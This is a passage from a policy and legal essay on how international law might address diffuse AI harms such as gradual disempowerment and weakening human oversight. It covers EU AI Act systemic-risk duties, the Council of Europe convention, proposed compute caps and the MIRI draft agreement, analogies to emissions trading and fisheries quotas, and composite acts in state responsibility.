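An AI treaty could use a similar criterion to cover new ways to do what states had already agreed to forbid. A ban on mass manipulation, for example, could apply to any AI system, including kinds that do not exist yet. The test of quantity could help too. If a company said it was collecting voice recordings to improve its transcription service but held far more than that required, an inspector could ask what the rest were for.

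But the criterion would hardly apply to gradual disempowerment, joint failure or thinning oversight, because the people who contribute to them have legitimate purposes, such as cutting costs, using a reliable model or answering applicants faster.

A drafter could declare some results unacceptable whatever anyone intended, but that would no longer be a test of purpose.

### The EU's duty to assess systemic risk

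The EU AI Act bans a list of practices and also places a broad duty on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which the Act defines widely enough to include harm to society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. All four are among the Global Call's domains. The companies must then look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include threats to critical infrastructure and democratic processes, as well as concentration of power.

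The open-ended part could therefore cover some of the ground of gradual disempowerment. But the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, while much of the replacement of human work may involve cheaper, less capable ones. Each company also assesses its own models, so every company could truthfully report that its model will have only a small effect on human influence, even if the combined effect were large.

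It is also unclear what a good assessment would look like. The Code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts do not agree on what it is. Methods from nuclear power and aerospace depend on engineers identifying most failures in advance, which they cannot do for general-purpose AI. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, but it concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons and some kinds of loss of control, and leaves out job losses and bias. If a company wrote one superficial page on concentration of power, a regulator would struggle to prove that it fell below the state of the art.

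The duty is better suited to the failure of one widely used model than to errors that different companies' models share. A provider knows roughly how many customers depend on its model and can study what would happen if it failed for all of them, but it cannot easily discover which errors competitors' models share with its own. The European Commission's AI Office could compare several companies' models if it obtained the right test results.

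Oversight mostly weakens inside the organisations that use AI, where the model provider can't see it. Article 14 and related duties cover some of those organisations, but only for uses that the Act classes as high-risk. If regulators traced the whole chain of decisions, as Paz recommends, they might find a reviewer who has three seconds per case, but Paz offers no data on how well tracing decisions this way works.

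The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine model providers for breaking it began only on 2 August 2026. Four months is too short to show whether the Commission would act against a company that studied the four named risks carefully and neglected the rest.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Tech Policy Press notes that the convention also urges states to consider moratoriums or bans on AI systems incompatible with those values.

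The duty falls on the state, so a government could not excuse itself by saying that each company's contribution was small. The convention also requires states to protect democratic institutions and people's ability to form opinions freely, which covers much of the political and cultural side of gradual disempowerment. It covers less of the economic side, because a fall in workers' bargaining power would matter under the convention only if it also damaged rights or democracy.

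The convention could apply to a shared credit model that discriminated against the same people at every bank, but probably not to a simple outage. It requires "adequate" oversight of AI systems, which could include checking whether human reviewers still catch errors. But states can choose how to deal with private companies and do not have to apply the convention's duties to them directly.

The convention has no court of its own. States must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, so no report could be due before 2027. This procedure therefore has no record yet of enforcing the convention's broad duties.

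### Whether a vague duty binds anyone

Some treaty duties are so vague that nobody can say whether a state has kept them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) cites the duty to "provide for high labor standards" in a labour agreement linked to the North American Free Trade Agreement. Compliance with a duty to "preserve human agency" could be just as hard to judge.

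A precise rule may change nothing if people already comply with it. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 would not affect them, but a sign saying "drive slowly" might slow them to 40. Likewise, a clear ceiling on training compute would make no difference if no developer planned to exceed it.

Abbott and colleagues distinguish between how precise a duty is, whether it is legally binding, and whether states have given a third party authority to interpret it. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned price-fixing by name, but it also banned any agreement between companies that distorted competition, a much vaguer standard. Over the following decades, the European courts, the Commission and the Council developed this standard into a detailed body of law that companies had to obey. The International Court of Justice can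 also clarify states' general duties, as it did in its 2025 climate opinion, although its advisory opinions are not binding.

These examples show that vague duties can bind, but they depend on institutions that most international agreements lack. Where no third party has authority to interpret vague duties, states usually interpret their own. The objection that vague duties don't bind would therefore apply to an AI treaty that set broad duties without giving a third party that authority.

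States might accept a weak agreement first and strengthen it later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed them, in mostly general terms, to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added precise limits on the chemicals responsible, and states later adopted a procedure for dealing with those that failed to comply. The ozone negotiators could measure the chemicals and name the companies that made them. Negotiators of an AI agreement would first have to find a comparable way to measure human influence or the quality of oversight, and to identify which companies affect them.

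An AI convention might start with a narrower duty, such as requiring each government to keep enough trained staff to run essential public services without AI. Independent reviewers could check this by having officials make a sample of decisions without AI, and publish the results. The duty would apply to the combined effect of many deployments, so reviewers would not have to decide which ones caused the damage.

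It would also give outsiders a say in how a country runs its public services. Bodansky describes a common objection to standards in domestic law, that they let unelected judges make decisions that belong to legislators. The objection would be stronger if foreign reviewers decided how much human involvement a country needed. A treaty could avoid this by requiring governments only to run the test, publish the results and explain how they would respond. More states would probably accept that, but a government could then comply fully while its staff lost the ability to do the work.

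## Whether a line can be drawn on a total

A precise rule can apply to a total as well as to single acts. Suppose a country caps the combined carbon dioxide emissions of its power stations at 100 million tonnes a year. An official can check compliance by adding up the stations' reported emissions and comparing the sum with the cap, without judging whether any station behaved reasonably. An aggregate cap like this is a bright-line rule, even though it limits a harm that no single station causes.

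But if the total comes to 101 million tonnes, it isn't clear who broke the rule. Governments usually solve this by dividing the total into allowances and forbidding anyone to emit without one. Each company then has its own bright line, and the lines add up to the cap. A new power station has to get allowances from existing stations, so the total stays the same however many companies take part.

### The parts of a cap

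A working cap has five parts. The European Union's emissions market, which began in 2005, has all of them:

| Part | What it settles | In the EU emissions market |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What inspectors count | A tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases |
| Total | How much everyone may do together | A cap that falls every year |
| Allocation | Who gets which share | Auctions, plus free allowances for some industries |
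| Monitoring | How regulators know what each company did | Yearly reports that independent verifiers check |
| Penalty | What a company pays for exceeding its share | €100 a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and it still owes the missing allowances |

Who gains from a cap depends on how allowances are allocated. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes two common ways to hand out free allowances. One is grandfathering, in which each company receives a fraction of what it used to emit. Applied to AI, if four companies used 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of computing last year and the fraction is 0.8, they receive 40, 24, 12 and 4, and the total falls from 100 to 80. A company that starts this year receives nothing and has to buy allowances from its competitors, so a cap on compute could protect the largest developers.

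Under benchmarking, a company's allowances depend on its current output and on a standard for how efficiently it should produce. A steelmaker that makes twice as much steel receives twice as many allowances. This rewards efficient companies, but it does not limit the total by itself, because allowances grow with output. The EU keeps its total fixed by scaling free allowances down if they would exceed the amount set aside for them. An AI scheme that used benchmarks without that step would not limit the total, just as the emissions test for cars does not.

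### Limits on authors that did not limit papers

In late 2026, two research institutions faced a surge in papers, much of it due to AI. Both limited the number of papers per person but set no limit on the total.

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a "stopgap" and explained that AI had weakened the practical limit on how fast people can produce papers. September submissions had grown from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. In October, the first month under the new limit, they reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

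Under a limit of two papers a month per submitter, 21,076 people can submit 42,152 papers, and each additional submitter can add two more. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit. A group of ten could then post 20 papers a month.

Submissions might have risen faster without the limit, since October is often busier than September. A per-person limit can also stop a few people from taking up most of the moderators' time. But the limit did not cap the total, which grew by 4.4%.

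STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, chose a stricter rule for 2027. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, so co-authors cannot avoid the limit by taking turns. The organisers say in *Explaining the New Policies* that they want to control the volume of submissions so that the committee can discuss papers properly. The two previous conferences each received about 800. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new policies. STOC now lists 1,665 submissions.

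Submissions to STOC roughly doubled, while those to two other theory conferences had recently grown by 50% and 66%. This comparison can't show what would have happened without the limit, but the rule still allows a large increase. If every paper had a single author, 333 people could have submitted all 1,665.

Either institution could have capped the total number of papers, at 40,000 a month for example, but it would then have needed a way to decide which papers to refuse. Accepting the earliest ones would reward haste, and choosing the best would use the reviewer time that the organisers were trying to save.

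### What proposed "compute caps" would limit

Several proposals for AI treaties use the word "cap" for a limit on each system. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines the cap as a ban on developing AI systems above an agreed compute threshold. The threshold would start at 10^24 FLOP, and developers of systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to follow safety rules. Governments would review the threshold at least once a year. The treaty sets no limit on how many systems developers may train below the threshold.

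Other proposals have the same structure. *Taking control* (2023) would forbid the most compute-intensive development, regulate a middle tier and leave most AI development unaffected. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists "compute caps" that regulators would enforce through physical limits on connections between chips. These caps would restrict how many chips can work together, but not how many groups of connected chips exist.

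A more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, include these provisions:

- **Training runs.** Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring. These limits apply to each run, and the number of runs is open.
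- **Clusters.** Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limits each site, and the number of sites is open.
- **Chip tracking.** Governments find existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. They would learn the total number of chips, which a cap would require, but tracking does not limit it.
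- **Existing models.** People may go on using them, however many copies they run.

A limit on each training run makes sense for MIRI's purpose, because a thousand small runs do not produce one superintelligent system. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would help against other risks, including mass unemployment. A halt would probably slow job losses that depend on better models, but companies could still replace workers with the models they already have.

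A cap on training compute leaves out the large amount of computing that goes into everyday use. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI processed about 2.5 billion prompts a day, at roughly 8 × 10^14 FLOP each. That comes to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, twice what the MIRI draft would allow for an entire training run.

A limit on chip production comes closer to capping the total. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found caps on chip production in two, the MIRI draft and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Both mainly aim to prevent large training runs, but a production cap would also restrict how fast the world's computing capacity could grow, whatever it was used for. It would not reduce existing capacity. If the 20.2 million existing AI chips stayed in use and factories made 5 million more a year, the number of chips would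 double in about four years.

Some newer proposals limit each company's risk or divide up its computing. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers capping each company's risk of disaster at close to 1% a month. If the risks are independent, a 1% monthly risk gives about an 11% chance of at least one disaster in a year with one company, and about 45% with five. The paper also considers requiring each company to use at least 70% of its computing for customers and at least 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for research on making AI more capable. If a company's computing grows tenfold, the amount available for that research grows tenfold too.

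### Whether the unit follows the harm

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate by the same amount whoever emits it, so companies can trade emission allowances without changing the total damage. The effect of a unit of computing depends on how it is used. The same number of operations could help chemists design a drug or replace the officials who check welfare claims. If computing were capped and the chemists sold their allowance to the welfare office, the total would stay within the cap while the harm increased.

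The possible units differ in which harm they follow and how easily regulators can count them:

| Unit | Harm it follows | Whether regulators can count it | Whether efficiency weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Few diffuse harms, since most come from use | Fairly well, even before training | Yes |
| Compute for running models | The amount of work AI does, but not its kind | Only with reliable meters or reports | Yes |
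| AI chips | Growth in AI use, loosely | Well for new chips, less well for existing ones | Yes |
| Running agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | Replacement of workers, roughly | Poorly, since an operator can merge ten agents into one | Yes |
| A supplier's share of critical services | Dependence on that supplier | Fairly well, from customers' contracts | No |
| Decisions without human review | Loss of oversight | Well as a number, poorly if reviews are careless | No |

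Training compute has practical advantages. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they learn what a model can do only afterwards. Compute also roughly tracks capability. But MIRI acknowledges that better data and algorithms can make a model more capable with less compute, and that nobody knows how many FLOP a dangerous system would need.

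Rising efficiency is the most serious problem for a limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year, and MIRI thinks the recent trend is faster. At a threefold rate, to keep a limit of 100 units equally strict, a regulator would have to cut it to 33 after one year, 11 after two and 4 after three. By comparison, the EU currently lowers its emissions cap each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline.

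The same trend would weaken the limit on small clusters. According to MIRI, 16 H100 chips would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. After two more years of threefold annual improvements, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, though they expect this to be controversial.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could have developed under various limits on computing, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. A cap may even encourage efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls on chips led Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train and run models.

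Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for the computing that companies use to run AI, in order to cut emissions and help smaller companies and universities compete. If a company answers the same number of questions with half the computing, it uses less electricity, which serves the goal of cutting emissions. But twice as much AI work then fits under the cap, which worsens the loss of human influence. As efficiency improves, a limit on computing becomes less and less useful for controlling what AI does.

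### Caps on chemicals, fish and carbon

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. It caps each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later agreed to end it. Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls.

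These limits apply to each country, as arXiv's applies to each submitter. But the number of countries cannot grow as the number of submitters can, and nearly every country has joined, so the national limits add up to a known total.

The treaty had several advantages. A few companies made most CFCs, with DuPont making about a quarter of the world's output, and chemists could develop substitutes for most uses. Scientists could also check total emissions by measuring concentrations in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen for several years although governments were reporting almost no production. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

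A cap on a total can set off a race if no one is allocated a share. In Alaska, regulators limited the total halibut catch, and boats raced to catch as much as they could before the limit was reached. By the early 1990s the season in the main fishing areas lasted two or three days a year. In 1995 regulators gave each boat owner a share of the total, and the season grew to about eight months.

Shares of this kind seem to help fish as well as fishers. In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), Costello, Gaines and Lynham compared more than 11,000 fisheries and found that those with tradable shares were about half as likely to have collapsed by 2003. Regulators had not assigned shares at random, so better management in general may explain part of the difference. Shares do not help if the total allowed catch is too high. In the 1980s Canadian scientists overestimated how many cod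 remained off Newfoundland, so the government set catch limits too high. The stock collapsed, and the government closed the fishery in 1992.

The EU emissions market covers roughly 10,000 power stations and factories, as well as some air and sea transport, so a cap can work with many participants. Emissions from the power stations and factories have fallen by about half since 2005, though recessions and subsidies for renewable energy account for some of the decline. The cap did very little at first because governments issued more allowances than companies needed for 2005–2007. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 a tonne in 2006 to almost nothing in 2007.

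A cap on one activity can shift effort to another that is not capped. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares a possible AI agreement with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's battleships, but for cruisers it limited only the size of each ship, to 10,000 tons, not their number. Navies then built many cruisers close to that size. Governments that capped training compute but not the use of trained models could expect a similar shift.

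### Which of these conditions AI meets

As with CFCs, a few companies control the production of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An inspectorate could therefore count new chips at a few factories.

Existing chips are harder to count. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it located held only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors could probably find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

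An aggregate cap could tolerate some of these gaps better than a ban on superintelligence could. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips might matter a great deal under a ban if it could train a dangerous system, but it would add only 0.005% to the world total that a cap limits. Many small hidden sites would be a serious problem for a cap, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

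Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for. A regulator could try to measure computing with meters on the chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that meters reliable enough for a treaty do not yet exist. Computing also has no equivalent of the air samples that exposed the secret production of CFC-11.

The greatest difference is in the available substitutes. Refrigerator makers could switch to another chemical and sell nearly the same product. Firms that wanted more AI than a cap allowed would look for ways to get it with fewer permitted chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), controls on chips encourage smuggling, algorithms that need less computing, and chip industries in countries that cannot import chips. All three would leave the diffuse harms in place. Human work is the substitute that would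 preserve human influence, but employers are often trying to avoid paying for it.

### When a limit should end

Most proposals to limit AI development treat the limits as temporary. Finke recommends that an agreement on training compute last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions under which development could safely continue. If governments could not agree on the organisation's conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a government could leave early with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

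A fixed end date is easy to check, but Finke warns that developers could prepare to expand as soon as the limit expires. The alternative is to require progress before lifting the limit, such as reliable safety methods or plans for mass job losses, but governments may disagree about whether they have achieved it. Finke found that none of the surveyed treaties specified when it should end because it had achieved its purpose. Most of their exit clauses dealt with states that wanted to leave before that point.

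These recommendations concern a limit on each training run, which governments could raise as AI became safer. But a cap on a diffuse harm might be needed indefinitely. Emissions limits remain useful for as long as emissions do damage, and people may want human review of official decisions even when AI is very safe.

How often governments need to revise a cap depends on its unit. A cap on computing would need frequent cuts to keep up with gains in efficiency, at least until governments decided to relax it. A rule that people must review at least 40% of decisions would mean the same thing after algorithms improved. Finke suggests that governments might not need to set conditions for relaxing a restriction if it captured the risk directly instead of through a proxy such as computing.

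### Which diffuse harms a cap could limit

A cap is most plausible for failures caused by dependence on one supplier. Regulators can count how many hospitals or payment systems use each supplier, there are few large suppliers, and customers can often switch to another. Market shares also add up to 100%, so a limit of 10% on each supplier guarantees at least ten suppliers, provided that every service has one.

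The limit should depend on how many failures a country can handle at once. The country in the earlier example had 100 AI systems and could cope with ten failing together. With a single supplier, failures would exceed ten three or four times a year. With ten independent suppliers of equal size, failures would exceed ten only if two or more suppliers failed together, which would happen once or twice a year. With twenty, three or more would have to fail together, which would happen about once in three years.

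Like any diversity rule, this cap would not prevent failures that suppliers have in common, such as those caused by a shared data centre or similar models.

A cap on decisions without human review is plausible inside government. A ministry makes the decisions itself, so it can count them and divide the limit among its offices without creating a market. For example, it could require people to review at least 40% of welfare refusals, and plant errors to check that the reviews were real. Across the whole economy, inspectors would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a decision, and companies could split or merge decisions to meet the target.

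Governments can measure total employment, but they can't reliably tell which jobs AI replaced. A tax may suit this harm better than a cap if each job replaced adds a little damage and there is no known threshold. Bornstein and Bedi mention a proposed "token tax" on the text that AI systems generate for paying users. It would make AI work more expensive without requiring a regulator to decide how much of it to allow. However, the tax would fall on output rather than lost jobs, and firms that ran their own models might avoid it.

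A cap is least plausible for gradual disempowerment as a whole. Human influence over the economy, culture and the state has no common unit, so a regulator could not add up the losses or give each company a share. A strict limit on total computing power could slow the process for a while, but only if the limit kept falling faster than AI became more efficient.

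## Whether many lawful acts can count as one wrong

Governments have to set a cap before the harm occurs, and nobody knows how to set one for human influence. A court can instead look back over a long series of lawful steps and decide that together they broke an obligation. International lawyers call such a series a composite act, and they disagree about which obligations a state can break this way.

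### What a composite act is

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted this rule in 2001 as Article 15 of its articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) regards many of them as reflecting customary law, which binds states without their signing anything. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) reprints them with the Commission's commentary.

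Under Article 15, a state can breach an obligation through "a series of actions or omissions defined in aggregate as wrongful". The commentary's main example is genocide, which occurs only once enough killings and other acts have accumulated, all with the intent to destroy a group. A single racist killing is a different wrong, just as an individual act of racial discrimination differs in kind from apartheid.

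The breach occurs when an act, together with the earlier ones, completes the wrong. The breach then counts as starting with the first act in the series, and it lasts for as long as the acts continue and still conflict with the obligation.

Suppose a trade agreement forbids systematic discrimination against foreign importers, and a tribunal decides that ten unfair refusals of permits amount to a system. A state's customs office unfairly refuses one permit a month, starting in January. The state breaches this duty only with the tenth refusal, in October, but the breach then runs from January. The Commission thought the prohibition would be less effective if the earlier acts fell outside it. If the agreement came into force only in April, the series would begin with April's refusal, and the tenth would not come until the following January. The tribunal could still use the refusals from January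 to March as evidence.

A pattern can matter in court without being a composite act. When Ireland complained to the European Court of Human Rights about the ill-treatment of detainees in Northern Ireland, the judges treated the practice as an accumulation of separate breaches, not as a further wrong. The pattern mainly helped Ireland procedurally, because Ireland did not have to show that each detainee had first exhausted remedies in British courts. Each act of ill-treatment was already unlawful by itself, which is not true of most steps towards a diffuse AI harm.

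The Commission's articles set out what follows when a state breaks an obligation, but the obligation itself, which lawyers call the primary obligation, has to come from a treaty or from custom. That obligation also determines how many acts are enough to break it. Many acts can therefore count as one wrong only if together they violate such an obligation.

### Which duties a state can break this way

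The Commission's commentary limits composite acts to breaches of obligations that "concern some aggregate of conduct and not individual acts as such". Its examples are genocide, apartheid, crimes against humanity, systematic racial discrimination, and systematic discrimination that a trade agreement prohibits. On this reading, Article 15 could apply to an AI harm only if states had accepted a duty defined in terms of conduct taken together.

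Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* argues for a broad reading of Article 15, under which a state can breach almost any obligation through a series of acts. The paper is about ransomware attacks, which criminals or governments may spread over thousands of small victims so that no single incident looks serious enough to violate international law. It points out that the text does not mention systematic duties, that the Commission offered its examples only as illustrations, and that this part of the articles classifies breaches, not obligations. It adds that tribunals have already found composite breaches of duties that are not systematic.

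The argument from the text is the weakest of these. The words "defined in aggregate as wrongful" suggest that a rule must define the total as wrongful, and the Commission read them that way. The tribunals' decisions, especially those on creeping expropriation, are better evidence.

A government normally has to compensate a foreign investor if it takes their property, but it can achieve much the same result without taking anything. For example, one office might shorten a factory's licence, another raise its charges and a third block its exports, leaving the investor with a factory they own but can't run. Investment tribunals and the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal treat such a sequence as a composite breach, meaning a single breach made up of several acts. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), the arbitrators wrote that one can see how far conduct violates a treaty only by looking at it as a whole.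 Other tribunals have applied the idea to denial of justice and, in one case, to a duty to exercise sovereignty over archipelagic waters reasonably.

Creeping expropriation resembles the problem critics raise with per-act bans, because steps that may each be permitted produce a forbidden result. It is much easier to litigate, though, because the claimant is a single investor who knows what the factory used to earn and has a strong reason to sue.

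The article's other main example is the "accumulation of events" doctrine in the law on force. A state may use force in self-defence only after an "armed attack", which must be graver than a minor border incident. In the *Nicaragua* case, the ICJ asked whether cross-border incursions amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". In *Oil Platforms*, it asked the same about one strike in combination with others. Just Security sees this as an application of Article 15's logic, and argues that the same logic should apply to lesser wrongs, such as violations of sovereignty. It concedes that the doctrine's status is contested. The lawyer Christian Tams has warned that the doctrine could become an "open-ended license to use force".

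This is a weaker precedent for AI than creeping expropriation, because even a small armed raid across a border is normally unlawful. A court that adds up the raids moves them into a graver category, but it does not turn lawful acts into a wrong.

Canada comes closer to treating many lawful acts as one wrong. Global Affairs Canada's *International Law applicable in cyberspace* (April 2022) says that a cyber operation violates another state's territorial sovereignty only if it has more than negligible effects. Having to restart a computer or reinstall its operating system is probably not enough. But a series of operations can cause enough harm to violate sovereignty even if no single one would. Canada would probably see no violation if a state's hackers forced one clinic to reinstall its software, but it might if they did this to every clinic in a province, especially since Canada counts health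 care among the government functions that other states must not disrupt.

The statement gives no number, and Canada decides case by case. The statement is also only one government's view of one rule. It is not settled how closely acts must be connected to form a series. Just Security quotes Belgium's requirement of "links in time, source, and cause" and Singapore's reference to hackers "acting in concert". Ransomware investigators look for coordination that the attackers have tried to hide, but there may be none when firms and ministries hand work to AI for separate reasons.

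### When many states contribute

Article 15 covers a breach by "a State". When several states contribute to a harm, the Commission starts from the principle that each state answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. Under Article 47, when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state can hold each of them responsible. This might apply if they acted jointly, or through a shared body such as a river authority.

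The rule does not apply to separate acts that add up. The International Law Commission gives the example of several states discharging pollutants separately into the same river. A court would judge each state on its own conduct, and none could avoid responsibility by blaming the others. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines, although it appears that Yugoslavia had laid them.

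Climate change is a much larger version of the polluted river. The International Court of Justice set out states' duties in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (July 2025), a unanimous advisory opinion requested by the UN General Assembly. The proceedings drew a record 91 written statements, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025).

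The Court said that the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment can apply where the harm comes from the combined acts of many states and private actors, even if nobody can easily identify one state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that a global problem falls outside this duty. The risk comes from the sum of all emissions over time, "not any specific emitting activity", so states have to assess cumulative effects. They may do so through general procedures that cover many activities at once, but should also assess particularly significant projects individually.

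The Court did not say that emitting greenhouse gases is itself wrongful. Völkerrechtsblog's *On the Science-Coloured Glasses of the ICJ* points out this gap between science and law, in which every tonne adds to the harm but no tonne is unlawful as such. Even when harm occurs, a state is responsible only if it breached its obligation of due diligence by failing to take the measures within its power, which include making laws, enforcing them and monitoring companies.

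This also answers the objection that private companies, not governments, produce most emissions. If a state fails to regulate companies as due diligence requires, that failure is its own omission, so nobody has to attribute the companies' conduct to the state.

The International Court of Justice also held that an injured state can invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoer separately. Just Security's *Climate-Vulnerable States Vindicated in the Hague* (2025), whose author had worked on the case for a conservation organisation, calls this a rejection of "drop in the bucket" arguments. It helped that scientists can calculate how much each state has emitted and that the climate convention requires states to report their emissions.

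A claimant can establish that a state acted wrongfully without proving damage, but must prove damage to obtain compensation. Some participants said that causation was impossible to show for such a diffuse harm and others wanted judges to presume it, but the Court accepted neither view. A claimant must show that climate change caused the event, such as a flood, and then how much of the damage a particular state's wrongful conduct caused. The link between the conduct and the damage has to be "sufficiently direct and certain", which judges would decide on the facts of each case.

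Some participants had relied on Article 15 to work out when a state's breach began. The Court left that question to future cases, because it depends on what a particular state did and when. It addressed total emissions by finding that each state has its own duty, and did not treat different states' emissions as one composite act.

### The Frankfurt pub

European competition law goes further, because the conduct of others can make a contract unlawful. In 1985 Stergios Delimitis leased a pub in Frankfurt from the Henninger brewery and agreed to buy at least 132 hectolitres of its beer a year. After he gave up the lease at the end of 1986, the brewery kept DM 6,032.15 of his deposit, partly as a penalty for buying too little beer. He sued, arguing that the contract was void under the European ban on agreements that restrict competition.

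A brewery's contract with one pub barely affects competition in a country's beer market. But other breweries had similar contracts, and about 60% of outlets in West Germany were tied to a supplier. In *Stergios Delimitis v Henninger Bräu AG* (1991), the Court of Justice of the European Communities told the German court to first consider whether competitors would find it hard to enter the market as a whole. That depends partly on how many pubs are tied, for how long and for how much beer. It also depends on whether a newcomer could buy an existing brewery, open new pubs or sell through independent wholesalers. If the market is open, none of the contracts is unlawful on this ground.

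If the market is closed, the court must then decide whether the brewery's own contracts contribute significantly to closing it. This depends on the brewery's market share, how many pubs it ties, and how long its contracts last. A small brewery that ties pubs for many years can contribute as much to closing the market as a larger one that regularly releases them. A brewery's contracts remain lawful if they contribute very little.

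The breweries in *Delimitis* did not have to be acting together, so the case is a better model than Article 15 for harm from independent actors, but it has two difficulties.

One is fairness, since the parties to such a contract generally don't know the outside facts that make it unlawful, as the Advocate General's opinion in the case, on lagen.nu, notes. A publican who has read the lease still can't easily find out how many other publicans have signed one.

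The other is that small contributors escape. Jones Day's *EU Commission Adopts Revised Safe Harbor Rules for Minor Agreements* (2014) reported that the European Commission had set numerical thresholds for the test that year. The Commission considered a market unlikely to be closed if such contracts covered less than 30% of it, and it set a threshold of 5% of the market for each firm. These figures brought the standard close to a bright-line rule and gave firms more certainty. But twenty breweries with 5% of the market each could tie every pub in a country without any of them exceeding the threshold for a single firm.

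### Forty approvals in one country

Suppose a government approves 40 AI systems for its welfare offices over four years. Each approval is lawful, but each ends effective human review of another 2.5% of the country's welfare decisions, because officials get so many cases that they can only sign what the system recommends. After the fortieth approval, no effective review is left. Over the same period, private firms that handle benefit claims in ten other states do the same. Someone then asks an international court to treat all these acts as one wrong.

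The court would first need a primary obligation. A treaty that banned welfare decisions without human approval would not help, because an official still signs every one. The duty in the climate opinion would not help either, since it protects the environment. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which requires adequate oversight, is a better candidate for the states that have joined it. But judges would have to decide whether oversight must be adequate for each system or across all of them. If they looked at each of the 40 systems separately, they might find nothing wrong with any of them. Human rights treaties might protect an applicant who was wrongly refused and could not appeal, but that claim would be about one person's treatment, not the loss of review across the country.

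States could remove the doubt by agreeing that each of them must keep effective human review of its welfare decisions as a whole. Because the duty itself would cover the decisions as a whole, it would satisfy even the narrow reading of Article 15. The claimant might not even need Article 15, because a state with no effective review left would be breaching one continuing duty, however many approvals led to that point.

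Attribution would be easy for the government's own acts. International law treats the conduct of any state organ as the conduct of the state, so if 40 offices had approved the systems, all the approvals would count as the state's acts, even if the offices had not consulted each other.

The approvals would also have to form a series. A court would probably accept that they formed one if they belonged to a single programme to automate welfare. The links between them would be weaker if each office bought a different system for its own reasons. The Commission's articles set no general rule on intent, so whether the state must have had a common plan depends on the obligation. Genocide requires a specific intent, but breaching a duty to keep human review probably would not, because people lose the review whether or not anybody planned it.

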